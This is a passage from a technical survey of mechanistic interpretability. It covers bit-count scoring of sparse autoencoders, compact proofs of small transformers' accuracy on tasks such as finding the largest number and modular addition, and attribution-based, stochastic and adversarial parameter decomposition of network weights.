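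Their example has two concepts, A and B, each either present or absent. An SAE can have one feature for each concept and use both when both concepts are present. It can instead have three features, for "A only", "B only" and "both", of which at most one is ever active. Both sets of features reconstruct the activations equally well. Suppose A and B each occur on 10% of inputs. They occur together on 1% of inputs if they are independent, but might occur together on 8% if they are strongly correlated.

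| | Together on 1% | Together on 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Average active features, two-feature dictionary | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average active features, three-feature dictionary | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Bits, two-feature dictionary | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| Bits, three-feature dictionary | 0.954 | 0.685 |

Splitting lowers L0 in both columns, as it always does in this example, but it lowers the bit count only when the concepts occur together often enough. With these probabilities, they must coincide on more than about 2.5% of inputs, a correlation of roughly 0.16. In practice the threshold should be higher if the dictionary has a fixed size, because a feature for "both" takes the place of one that could represent something new.

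As with the coloured shapes, the result depends on the code, and here the sender must encode each feature separately. This example has only four possible messages: neither concept, A only, B only, or both. A code that assigned codewords to these messages by frequency would need 0.938 bits in the first column and 0.680 in the second, whichever dictionary the sender used, so splitting would save nothing. With separate encoding, the extra feature saves bits in the second column because it captures a correlation between A and B that the code would otherwise ignore.

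### Animals and birds

The example of hierarchical concepts is similar. Suppose that 20% of inputs mention an animal and half of those mention a bird. An ordinary SAE would tend to learn one feature for birds and another for all other animals, each active on 10% of inputs. Encoding them separately costs 0.938 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues proposed a tree instead: the sender first says whether there is an animal, and only if there is one, whether it is a bird. That costs

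H(0.2) + 0.2 × H(0.5) = 0.722 + 0.2 = 0.922 bits.

L0 gives the opposite ranking. The ordinary SAE has 0.2 active features on average and the tree has 0.3, because "animal" and "bird" are both active whenever the input mentions a bird. (The paper's formula adds the conditional probability of a bird given an animal, and would give 0.7, which appears to be a slip.)

The tree takes fewer bits because its code uses the fact that "bird" and "other animal" never occur together. A sender with the ordinary dictionary could use the same fact. The three possibilities of no animal, a bird and another animal have probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the best code for them also takes 0.922 bits. A sender who used the features "animal" and "bird" but encoded them separately would need 1.191 bits. Knowledge of the hierarchy therefore lowers the bit count whether it is built into the dictionary or the code.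 Ayonrinde and colleagues preferred to build it into the SAE, because otherwise it is hard to identify which features depend on which.

### Ties between equally sparse codes

Another argument for counting bits, which followed soon after the original proposal, concerns a single set of activations and a fixed dictionary. Suppose the dictionary contains directions f₁, f₂ and f₃, where f₃ = f₂ − αf₁ for some number α. The sum f₁ + f₂ then has two descriptions, either f₁ and f₂, each with strength 1, or f₁ with strength 1 + α and f₃ with strength 1. Both rebuild the activations exactly and use two features, so they have the same error and L0. A standard SAE selects descriptions for accuracy and sparsity, which don't distinguish between these two. But f₂ and f₃ have different labels, so the explanation a person reads depends on which description the SAE happened to produce. This ambiguity is called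 *incoherence*.

Description length can usually break the tie because some strengths are more common than others. Suppose α is 3, and f₁ has strength 1 in a quarter of its appearances and strength 4 in one of every 64. The first description then needs 2 bits for f₁'s strength, and the second needs 6.

Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 language models, contains an example. In a dictionary of about 16,000 features for layer 16, three features approximately satisfy the relation with α = 0.01. The machine-written labels of the first two refer to symbols, while the description that uses the third refers to expressing inability. The search that found this example took a few minutes on a laptop, so there may well be better ones. However, because α is so small, f₂ and f₃ should be almost the same direction, and f₁ has a strength of 1 in one description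 and 1.01 in the other. The example may therefore mainly show that labels are unreliable, a problem that counting bits doesn't fix.

One can also reply that an SAE's encoder always gives the same description for the same activations. People label a feature by looking at the inputs on which that encoder activates it, so the alternative description may never arise. On this view, the encoder and the dictionary together provide the explanation. In the incoherence argument, the encoder is only a convenience, because a different encoder trained for the same dictionary might resolve the ties differently. Anyone who accepts that argument has a reason to want a rule such as "use the fewest bits". But how good the rule is depends on the code used to count the bits, and the shortest description of some activations need not match the concepts that the network uses.

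### Groups of features in a vision model

Ayonrinde and colleagues were especially interested in trees where a whole group of directions switches on together. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) developed that idea and tested it with a more complete bit count. Their team included Pearce and Sharkey, two of the three people who made the original proposal.

Some concepts vary continuously. An image-recognition network may represent the orientation of a curve, for instance, which can be any angle. An ordinary SAE tends to use a separate feature for each range of angles. Fel and colleagues instead group the directions into *blocks*. A block is active or inactive as a unit, and the numbers inside it say where the input falls within the concept. For each activation vector they add up the bits for four things:

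- which blocks are active
- the numbers inside those blocks
- the remaining error, described to the chosen tolerance
- a share of the dictionary, spread over all the tokens.

Naming blocks takes far fewer bits than naming separate directions. Picking 16 blocks out of 8,192 takes about 164 bits. If each block contains three directions, picking the same 48 directions individually out of 24,576 would take about 497 bits. The message also includes the remaining error, as in Ramírez and Sapiro's count, so Fel and colleagues could compare SAEs whose reconstructions differ in accuracy.

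They also gave a practical reason for their tolerance. They rounded the activations of DINOv3, a vision model, more and more coarsely and measured how well simple classifiers could use them. Performance at recognising and outlining objects hardly dropped until the explained variance fell to about 80%. Depth estimation needed an explained variance of about 90% to keep 95% of its accuracy.

Fel and colleagues then trained 288 dictionaries on DINOv3, using three versions of the method. In the version that forces the directions in a block to be perpendicular, blocks gave a shorter description at every dictionary size and sparsity than an ordinary SAE with as many features as there were blocks. Descriptions were shortest with blocks of two to four directions. Consistent with this, a separate measurement found that blocks with room for up to 16 directions used about three on average. Individual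 blocks also detected object classes better than individual SAE features did, so here the shorter description was also more useful on a task that the bit count did not measure.

The size of the best block is less certain. In the version with the fewest constraints, it was between one and three directions, and a block of one direction is an ordinary feature. Fel and colleagues describe the minima as shallow and trust only the direction of the effect. They also estimated most of the description lengths from variances, using a formula for normally distributed data, instead of encoding a message. DINOv3 processes images, so the best block size for a language model could be different.

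### Evidence from language models

Two other studies from 2026 are relevant to language models, although neither counts all the bits. In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) also use the picture of a sender and a receiver, but they measure the message by L0 and don't count the decoder. They ask how requiring each feature to stand for a single concept affects L0 and accuracy. In a simplified model, they prove that when the best SAE at a given L0 mixes concepts, any SAE that is at least as accurate without mixing them must use more active features. The incentive is the same as in the splitting example, where counting bits weakens but doesn't remove it.

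Mencattini and colleagues turned this result into a test for measures of interpretability. They reasoned that if allowing more features and more error makes unmixed dictionaries possible, a good measure should tend to improve as those limits loosen. They applied the test to published SAEs for Gemma, and no common measure clearly passed. The most resource-intensive one, in which a language model writes and checks labels, moved in the wrong direction for 89% of the pairs they compared among one type of SAE. This may reflect the SAEs as much as the measure, because the theory describes the least mixed dictionary possible within each limit, and ordinary training might not find it.

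The other study shows that two descriptions of nearly equal length and error can preserve different information, so an error tolerance does not guarantee which information survives. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, trained pairs of SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and about 31 active per token. At 7 bits per strength, both members of a pair needed about 650 bits per token by the simple bound, and their squared errors differed by less than half a percent. One member of each pair was also trained so that simple linear predictors fitted to its reconstructions would give the same answers as predictors fitted to the original activations. This reduced the disagreement between the two sets of predictors by 10.6% to 11.4% on new data.

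Ayonrinde and colleagues also allow a tolerance on the network's predictions, but that doesn't entirely solve this. On ordinary text, the SAEs with the extra goal disturbed GPT-2's predictions no more on average than their partners did, within a margin Deshpande had set. But they did worse on a standard test of whether the model can work out which of two named people receives something in a sentence.

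## Compact proofs of a model's accuracy

An SAE whose average error is within tolerance can still lose information that the network needs for a particular task. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed a stricter test, in which they turn an explanation of a network into a mathematical proof that the network answers at least a certain share of all possible inputs correctly. They score the explanation on how much computation it takes to check the proof and how close the proved minimum accuracy is to the network's true accuracy.

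### The task and the brute-force proof

Gross and colleagues chose a task small enough to check completely. The network receives a sequence of four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. It is a very small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, with one layer and one attention head. It lacks the blocks of non-linear neurons, called MLPs, that language models also contain. The researchers trained 151 copies from different random starting points, and on average the copies answered correctly on 99.92% of sequences.

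Each proof consists of a program that reads the network's weights and outputs a number, such as 0.95, and a hand-written argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The same argument works for all networks of the same design, so nearly all of a proof's length comes from running the program. Gross and colleagues therefore measure length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs, and don't count the time people spend studying the network to find the proof. The program may use an explanation of the network, but its output must be a valid lower bound on accuracy even if the explanation is false.

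The simplest program runs the network on all 16.8 million possible sequences and counts the right answers. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy but takes an estimated 140 trillion operations. At the other extreme, a program that always outputs 0 is valid and takes no work, but it proves nothing of interest. Running the network on half of the inputs would prove an accuracy of about 50%. A good explanation should allow a better trade-off between the amount of computation and the accuracy proved.

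Testing the network on 10,000 random sequences would estimate its accuracy to within a tenth of a percentage point, but random tests can miss rare failures. They also require no understanding of the network, so their results can't show whether an explanation is any good.

In an interview with Filan (2025), *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross stressed that a compact proof compresses the record of running the network on every input, not the network itself. A dictionary of features can shorten this record, and so the proof, even when the dictionary takes more bits than the network it describes, because only a few features are active on each input.

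### How the network finds the largest number

The network puts most of its attention on the largest number and copies that number to the output. Attention is a set of weights, adding up to 1, that determine how much information the network takes from each position. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight, relative to the others, by about 3.4.

The network computes these weights from a 64 × 64 table of scores, with a row for each possible last number in the sequence and a column for each number it might attend to. The last number hardly affects the pattern of attention, though in principle it could change the whole pattern. Singular value decomposition splits a table into simpler patterns, ordered by strength. Here the strongest pattern, in which scores rise with the size of the number attended to, is about 620 times as strong as the next.

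The remaining influences are small. Removing the effect of a number's position on attention leaves the accuracy essentially unchanged. The direct path from the last number to the output, which bypasses attention, contributes little. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small.

### Skipping cases

The attention head outputs a weighted average of contributions from the four positions, so a proof can avoid checking most sequences individually. In the sequence 10, 23, 50, 31, the largest number is 50, the last is 31, and the other two are potential distractions. Gross and colleagues prove roughly that if the network answers correctly whenever the distractions are all the same number, as in 10, 10, 50, 31 and 23, 23, 50, 31, then it also answers correctly when they are mixed.

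The program therefore only has to check combinations of the largest number, the last number and one other number. There are about 87,000 of these, each with a few variants for how often the third number appears. The program assumes the order that is worst for the network instead of trying different orders. The number of combinations grows with the cube of the number of possible values, so Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof. It guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3% in about 34 million operations, roughly 4 million times fewer than brute force.

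A *sub-cubic* proof must avoid checking every combination of three numbers. It can do this because larger numbers receive more attention. If the third number is well below the largest, it receives little attention and its exact value hardly matters, so the program can treat all sufficiently small numbers as one case and use the worst of them. It also uses the worst contribution the direct path could make, without checking which last number produces it. This proof takes about 2 million operations and guarantees an accuracy of 70.2%.

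Taking the worst case of each term separately can make a bound much looser than necessary. Suppose the network's margin for the right answer is the sum of two terms, which are +10 and −10 for even numbers and −10 and +10 for odd numbers. The sum is always 0, but adding the two separate minimums gives −20. Gross and colleagues reduce this looseness by moving the average part of one term into the other before taking the minimums. Without this step, the sub-cubic proof guarantees only 34.9% accuracy.

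Their most compact proofs also avoid calculating the full table of attention scores. They use the dominant size pattern and put a bound on how much everything else in the table could matter. Including variations, Gross and colleagues built 102 proof strategies and ran them on all 151 networks. These are the averages for five of them, with operations and unexplained dimensions (explained below) rounded to the nearest power of two:

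| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Size pattern, careful bound on the rest | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |
| Size pattern, cheapest bound on the rest | 2 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

The last three proofs require about the same amount of computation because they all include a computationally intensive step, multiplying out the matrices responsible for copying. Gross and colleagues found no way to check that the network copies numbers correctly with much less computation. The shortcuts for attention reduce the computation only in the other part of the proof, and for a network of this size the reduction barely changes the total.

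Compact proofs save much more computation on longer inputs. Gross and colleagues also trained networks to find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. Brute force for 20 numbers would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, 2⁷⁰ times as many as it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%.

### Faithfulness and the tightness of the bound

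Types of proof that use more knowledge of the mechanism tend to guarantee lower accuracy. One would expect this of lossy compression, so it need not count against the method. An explanation leaves out details, and the proof has to assume the worst about them.

A fairer comparison is to use the same type of proof for every network and see whether those that fit the explanation better get better bounds. Several of the proofs assume that attention follows the size pattern alone. Across the 151 networks, the stronger this pattern was relative to the next one, the higher the proved accuracy tended to be. In the strategy with the clearest trend, the ratio of the two patterns' strengths accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound. For longer inputs the figure was between 22% and 42%. Faithfulness therefore affects tightness, but most of the variation between networks has other causes.

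### Unexplained dimensionality

To test whether shorter proofs contain more understanding, Gross and colleagues needed a measure of understanding other than length. They defined the *unexplained dimensionality* of a proof as the number of free parameters needed to fully describe the network's behaviour, assuming the structure used in the proof is correct.

A proof uses the structure of some parts of the network and treats the rest as black boxes. Each black box is a table of inputs and outputs, and its unexplained dimensionality is the number of output values in the table. For example, a box that takes one of 64 numbers and returns two values contributes 128. The total for the proof is the sum over all its black boxes. The brute-force proof treats the whole network as one black box that returns 64 scores, one for each possible answer, on each of 16.8 million sequences, or about 1.1 billion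 values in total. The cubic proof replaces this table with a handful of much smaller ones.

Gross and colleagues plotted unexplained dimensionality against the number of operations and found what they call a "suggestive correlation", with longer proofs leaving more unexplained, but they did not give a coefficient. Most of the difference is between brute force and the other proofs. Among the more compact proofs in the table above, one with 4,000 unexplained dimensions takes more operations than one with 8,000.

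The correlation also follows partly from the definitions. Unexplained dimensionality is meant to count what the proof has to check by enumeration, which takes operations, so a proof with large black boxes will nearly always be long. The correlation shows that the two calculations agree, but is weak evidence that either one measures understanding in the ordinary sense.

### Why small errors add up

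The biggest losses in the compact proofs come from parts of the network that seem to do nothing. The table of attention scores is the product of four matrices. After the strongest patterns are removed, the rest of each matrix looks like random noise, which Gross and colleagues call *structureless* noise. It has little effect on the network's answers, but a proof must show that it can't have a large one.

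Random errors mostly cancel, but a worst-case bound can't rely on that. If 100 errors are each +1 or −1 at random, their sum is typically about 10 away from zero, but the worst possible sum is 100. When matrices are multiplied together, the worst case for one matrix is combined with the worst case for the next, and the gap grows at every step. For the network they studied most closely, Gross and colleagues calculated how much the leftover noise could change the difference between two attention scores:

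| Method | Largest possible change |
|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices | 1.85 |
| Multiply out part of the product | 5.7 |
| Combine worst cases without multiplying | 97 |
| Use only the overall size of each matrix | 2,732 |

On the same scale, raising a number by 1 increases its attention score by about 7. The true error of 1.85 is therefore too small to change which of two numbers gets more attention. But a proof that shows only that the error is at most 97 can't rule out that the network attends more to the smaller of two numbers that are up to 13 apart. This looser bound is the main difference between the last two proofs in the earlier table, and it lowers the guaranteed accuracy from 67.5% to 31.6%.

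In this network, the problem arises only because Gross and colleagues were looking for the shortest possible proof, since four small matrices are easy to multiply together. Large models have many layers with non-linear steps between them, so their matrices can't be combined this way. A checker would have to consider how the noise might affect each non-linear step, which soon takes as much computation as running the model on every input. Gross and colleagues suspect that even when errors don't build up across layers, there is often no short, human-readable reason why.

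Researchers disagree about whether this rules out proofs for large models. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work, considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable in the long run and favours heuristic arguments, which estimate the errors instead of bounding them. Gross was more hopeful in the interview with Filan, saying he had not yet met a fundamental obstacle. He suggested fine-tuning networks to suppress noise that serves no purpose. But some of what looks like noise in one calculation is useful in another, so it can't just be removed. He thought researchers might have to rearrange the network so that this noise cancels in a systematic way that is easy to prove. None of this has yet produced a guarantee for a large language model.

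### Modular addition

The network in the original study had no MLP. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, took on a network that has one. It adds two numbers modulo 59, which is like adding hours on a clock with 59 hours instead of 12. Earlier researchers had worked out that such networks represent numbers as positions on a circle, and had proposed two accounts of how they score a possible answer c to the sum a + b:

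clock: cos(k(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(k(a − b)/2)| · cos(k(a + b − c))

Here k is one of several frequencies that a network uses. Both scores favour the right answer, because cos(k(a + b − c)) reaches its maximum of 1 when c = a + b. The pizza version has an extra factor that is close to zero for some pairs of a and b, so the right answer barely stands out for those pairs at that frequency. Both accounts treated the MLP as a black box. Researchers had run it on every input, so they knew what it computed but not how.

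Yip and colleagues found that the MLP approximates an integral. Each of its 512 neurons contributes something like a thin rectangle under a curve, and the sum of the rectangles approximates the area. The exact area is ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)), the term that favours the right answer. They bounded the error by noting that the curve's slope is never steeper than 2, so a rectangle's height can differ from the curve by at most twice the distance from the point where the neuron samples it. Adding up these differences takes one pass through the neurons, and the resulting bound holds for every a, b and c.

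This bound was between 48% and 70% of the average size of the integral for the network's four main frequencies, while the true error was between 3% and 5%. A bound below 100% is informative, since an explanation with no connection to the network shouldn't produce one, but it is still at least ten times too high. Some rectangles overlap while others leave gaps, and these errors partly cancel. Yip and colleagues knew of no way to account for this with little computation, which is much the same difficulty as with structureless noise. Their bound also applies only to the MLP's approximation and does not guarantee the accuracy of the whole network.

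The same investigation explained why the clock formula fitted the network's scores better than the pizza formula, even though the network's design is supposed to produce the pizza algorithm. The clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the scores, compared with 86% for the pizza formula. Yip and colleagues split the neurons' response into two components and found that the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in one of them. The difference came from weaker signals in the same neurons at twice the main frequency. These signals help the right answer in just the cases where the pizza score is weak, so the total fits the clock formula better. The error bound supported the claim about integration, but this finding about the clock and the pizza rested on ordinary statistical evidence from studying the neurons' frequencies.

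### Group operations

Proofs played a more direct part in another dispute, about how small networks combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied these networks in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. There are 120 such rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) had argued that the networks turn each rearrangement into a matrix, multiply the matrices and read the answer off the product. Stander and colleagues (2024) argued that the neurons instead rule out whole sets of answers, such as all rearrangements that move a particular object to a particular place. Such sets are called cosets, so this second account is called the coset explanation.

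Wu and colleagues tested explanations by the following method:

1. Use the explanation to construct an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. Find the margin by which the idealised network prefers the right answer to any other.
3. Bound how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than the possible difference. The real network must be right on all of these.

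The coset explanation gave a bound of 0% for all 100 trained networks. It leaves many of the weights undetermined, so the proof had to use the worst case for them, and the possible difference was then always larger than the margin. The matrix explanation gave no useful bound either, because it leaves out how the neurons carry out the multiplication.

Wu and colleagues then found structure missing from both earlier accounts. The matrices shuffle a small set of vectors among themselves, and each neuron corresponds to a pair of these vectors. In an idealised network built this way, all 14,400 inputs are equivalent, so a single run can check them all. The resulting proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force, and its advantage grows with the number of possible rearrangements. The guaranteed accuracy averaged 50.4%, but it was close to 100% for about half the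 networks and 0% for most of the rest.

Wu and colleagues inspected the networks with poor bounds and found that many departed from the explanation. In some, a quantity that should have been constant varied from neuron to neuron, and in others, some of the pairs of vectors were missing. Among the 55 networks without either problem, the average guaranteed accuracy was 91.7%.

The earlier accounts were correct but incomplete. All the networks had the properties that Chughtai and Stander had each described, and Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's response to one of its inputs has the new structure exactly when it has both of the old ones. In this case, the proof distinguished a complete explanation from an incomplete one, which a more common test did not do. In that test, researchers alter parts of the network and see how its performance changes. The coset explanation had passed it, but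 Wu and colleagues got similar results from the same alterations on a network for which the coset explanation could not be true.

A bound of 0% is much weaker evidence than a bound near 100%. Wu and colleagues concede that they may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions when they translated the informal coset explanation into a proof. A high bound can't be an accident of the translation, because the proof guarantees that the model is at least that accurate.

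### Attempts to go further

People wrote all of these proofs by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls this the main bottleneck for larger models and proposes deriving proofs from a *sparse crosscoder*, an SAE trained on the activations of all layers together. Gross described the plan to Filan when the project was about four weeks old. The proof would list the active features for every input in a dataset. A checker would first work out how well the network would predict if those features described it perfectly, then bound how far the real network could depart from that ideal. To avoid running every input, the checker would pass each feature through the network separately and measure how strongly each pair of features interacts.

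The computation this requires grows with the square of the number of features. A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, so the method would save work only on a very large dataset. Gross also expected the bounds to be vacuous unless there were nearly as many features as data points, because the errors would grow quickly from layer to layer. He planned to use the sizes of the interactions to locate what the crosscoder fails to explain, without completing the proof. That could be a useful diagnostic, but it wouldn't provide the guarantee that a proof would.

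A proof can also cover fewer inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from an observation about a transformer's attention on one input, such as which positions receive the most attention, and certifies that it holds for every input within a bounded distance of the original. However, an explanation could pass this test around one input and fail elsewhere.

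### Whether short proofs require understanding

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test of both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation. This relies on a link between short proofs and understanding. Gross and colleagues claim that short proofs both require and provide understanding. These claims only make sense for proofs with a reasonably tight bound, since a minimal proof can show that accuracy is at least 0% without any understanding of the model.

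There is fairly good evidence that understanding a model helps in writing compact proofs of its accuracy. The sub-cubic proofs rely on specific facts about attention, and Gross and colleagues could not shorten the part of the proof that covers copying, the step whose mechanism they understood least. The group-operation networks provide stronger evidence, because two partial explanations gave no useful bound on accuracy and a fuller one did.

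But very little understanding of a network can be enough to shorten a proof enormously, so a proof's length is clearly not proportional to how much its author knows. Gross told Filan that the step from brute force to the cubic proof needs only one insight, that the network gets its answer by attending to a single number. The proof doesn't need the fact that this is the largest number. This step saves far more work than any later one, a factor of about 4 million for sequences of four numbers and much more for longer sequences.

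The bound also depends on the proof-writer's skill. Shifting averages from one term to another raised the sub-cubic guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%, with no noticeable change in the computation required or the unexplained dimensionality. Gross and colleagues simplified the direct path in the same way in two proofs but bounded the leftover error differently, and the guaranteed accuracy was 63.3% in one and 0.0003% in the other. Comparing two explanations by their proofs is therefore fair only if the proofs were written with equal skill, much as a comparison of bit counts depends on the choice of code.

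It is also unclear whether the claim holds for proofs that people did not design. Researchers who had already studied the network designed all 102 strategies, so their proofs unsurprisingly reflected what they knew. Gross hopes that proofs could eventually serve as a target for automated interpretability, because an explanation that merely sounds plausible would not score well. But a proof's length does not include the work of finding it, and an automated search might find a short proof that relies on facts no person would recognise as an explanation.

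### Whether short proofs provide understanding

There is less evidence for this direction. In the example Gross and colleagues give, replacing the direct path's effect for each last number with the average effect hardly changed the bound, which shows that the path depends little on the last number. This is a minor finding that they could have made by looking at the weights. They acknowledge that their proofs did not lead to any qualitatively new insights.

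In two follow-ups, researchers found where their explanation was incomplete by trying to write a short proof, but they still had to inspect the network to find out what was missing. Yip and colleagues wanted a bound they could check in one pass through the neurons, so they had to ask how the MLP works, which led them to discover the integral. Wu and colleagues learned from failed proofs that about half of their networks did not work as they had thought.

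## Short descriptions of the parameters a network uses

Wu and colleagues could write a useful proof only after they had worked out by hand how their networks' weights were organised. *Parameter decomposition* is an attempt to find that kind of structure automatically, by splitting a network's weights into parts so that the network needs only a few simple parts for each input. The score is again a description length, but now of the weights that the network uses on an input.

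Most interpretability research describes activations rather than parameters. Activations are the results of a computation, and Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues that reading them doesn't immediately explain how the network produced them. An SAE may have a feature for Albert Einstein, but the feature alone doesn't show which weights create or use it.

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) gave another reason, which concerns feature splitting. Suppose a layer just multiplies its input by a fixed matrix. A *transcoder*, which resembles an SAE but predicts a layer's output from its input, can describe this layer with more and more features, each active on fewer inputs, even though the layer does only one thing. If the parts of a description must add up to the layer's actual weights, there is less freedom to invent new parts.

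### Mechanistic description length

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), introduced by Braun and colleagues, treats all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers, θ, and splits it into components, each a list of the same length, that add up to θ. The method aims to use as few components as possible for each input and to give each component a low *rank*. A matrix of rank one responds to one direction in its input and produces output along one direction. A matrix of rank two is the sum of two such matrices, and so on.

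The *mechanistic description length* combines these two aims. With C components in total, the length for one input is the sum of

log₂ C + α × rank

over the components that the input needs. Naming a component takes log₂ C bits, and α is the number of bits needed to state how much each rank-one part contributes.

Suppose there are 1,024 components and α is 8. Two rank-one components take 36 bits on an input that needs both. Merged into one component of rank two, they take 26, because the sender names one component instead of two. But an input that needs only one part now also takes 26 bits instead of 18, so merging saves bits only if the parts usually occur together. A larger α makes the decomposition finer. The shortest description has a single component, the whole network, when α is zero, and only rank-one components when α is very large.

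The length also depends on how the network divides a computation among its layers. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that a computation spread over two layers may get a higher rank than essentially the same computation in one layer.

The formula leaves out the numbers inside the components. The sender transmits these numbers only once, as with an SAE's decoder, but leaving them out allows a useless description to score very well.

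### A lookup table that explains nothing

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, give a counterexample. For every input x in the training data, make up a low-rank component θₓ that produces the right output on x when the network uses no other component:

f(x | θₓ) = f(x | θ).

We label θₓ as important on x and unimportant on every other input. These components won't add up to the network's weights θ, so we add one more component, equal to θ minus their sum, and label it unimportant on every input.

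This decomposition meets all the requirements so far. The components add up exactly to the weights, the important ones reproduce every output, and each input needs only one. With a million inputs, identifying that component takes about 20 bits. Yet the components are only a list of the training data and the network's answers. Anyone could construct them without looking inside the network, and they don't show how it computes its answers or what it will do on a new input.

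If the numbers inside the components were counted, this table would be a long description, because a million components would take up far more space than a small network. Braun and colleagues had described an earlier form of the same problem, in which the components are many expert networks, each specialised in particular tasks that the real network can do, plus a remainder that makes the sum correct. The experts need not work in the same way as the real network.

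Both papers exclude such cases with a stricter requirement. It must be possible to remove the unimportant components in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output. A network with a single weight shows why this works. The network multiplies its input by 3, and the training data contain only the inputs 1 and 2. A lookup table has θ₁ = 3, θ₂ = 3 and a remainder of −3. On the input 1, where only θ₁ is important, the output should be 3:

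| Components in use | Total weight | Output |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 3 | 3 |
| θ₁ only | 3 | 3 |
| θ₁ and θ₂ | 6 | 6 |
| θ₁ and the remainder | 0 | 0 |

Removing all the supposedly unimportant components together doesn't change the output, because the effects of θ₂ and the remainder cancel out. Removing only one of them does change it, which reveals the problem. The correct decomposition has one component, the weight 3, and passes this test.

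The requirement also lets explanations of single inputs combine into an explanation of the whole network. If one input needs one set of components and another input needs a different set, the two sets together must still give the right output on both. In the lookup table they don't, because θ₁ and θ₂ together multiply by 6.

### Removing parts at random

Even without partial removal, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to keep or remove 10,000 components, too many to check. APD instead estimates each component's importance from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the weights. It keeps the k components with the highest estimates and trains them to reproduce the output. This worked on toy networks, but the estimates can be poor, someone has to choose k in advance, and every component takes as much memory as the whole network.

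*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addressed all three problems with a method called SPD. SPD splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, which need much less memory, and trains small functions to predict each piece's *causal importance* g on each input, a number from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). During training, it multiplies each piece by a random number between g and 1, so less important pieces can shrink more, and compares the resulting output with the original. Training also penalises high importances, so a piece should get one only if removing it changes the output.

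On two toy networks where the right answer was known, SPD's components pointed in the right directions and were within about 1% of the right size. APD's components pointed in nearly the right directions but were 7% to 11% too small.

SPD also corrected one of APD's results. A toy network with 50 neurons computed 100 simple functions, and APD had split the network's output matrix into 100 components, roughly one for each function. SPD found 50 pieces that the network used together, which suggests a single component of rank 50. The three researchers attributed APD's result to a poor choice of k. A decomposition can therefore look sensible even when its structure comes from a setting chosen beforehand.

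### Adversarial parameter decomposition

Random removals worked on toy networks but were too weak a test for language models. The most damaging combination of removals can be far worse than a typical one, and random sampling is unlikely to find it. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added an optimiser that searches for removals that change the output as much as possible. They call this method adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD.

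VPD writes each weight matrix W as a sum of rank-one pieces plus a remainder:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

The direction v is what a piece reads from its input, and u is what it writes to its output. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which matters because networks seem to fit more mechanisms into a matrix than it has dimensions. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and VPD always treats it as removable. Training minimises five quantities together:

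| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under the worst removals that the optimiser finds |
| Random reconstruction | Changes in the output under random removals |
| Importance minimality | The total importance of the pieces on each input |
| Frequency minimality | Pieces that many inputs need |
| Remainder size | The part of the weights that the pieces don't cover |

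A separate neural network predicts the importances from the original network's activations. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. The receiver of a description doesn't need this network, because the sender lists the important pieces. But the list doesn't explain why an input needs those pieces. Finding out which pieces a new input will need requires running the separate network or testing directly which pieces can be removed.

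### Why a piece used more often needs more bits

The frequency term deals with pieces that serve two unrelated mechanisms. Two mechanisms can share a rank-one piece if, for example, they write in the same direction. Giving each mechanism its own piece wouldn't reduce the number of important pieces on any input, so the importance term doesn't encourage it.

Bushnaq and colleagues justify an extra penalty by asking how precisely the sender must state a piece's numbers. Rounding to b bits leaves an error of about 2⁻ᵇ. Assume that this error does no harm on tokens that don't need the piece, and that on the others it changes the output by a(2⁻ᵇ)ⁿ, for some constants a and n. If s tokens need the piece, the total change is s·a·2⁻ⁿᵇ. To keep this below a tolerance ε, the sender needs

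b > (log₂ s + log₂(a/ε)) / n.

The number of bits therefore grows with the logarithm of how often the network uses the piece. With n = 2, a = 1 and ε = 1/64, a piece that the network uses on 16 tokens takes 5 bits per number. A piece that it uses on 1,024 tokens takes 8 bits per number, because each rounding error does damage 64 times as often and so has to be 8 times smaller.

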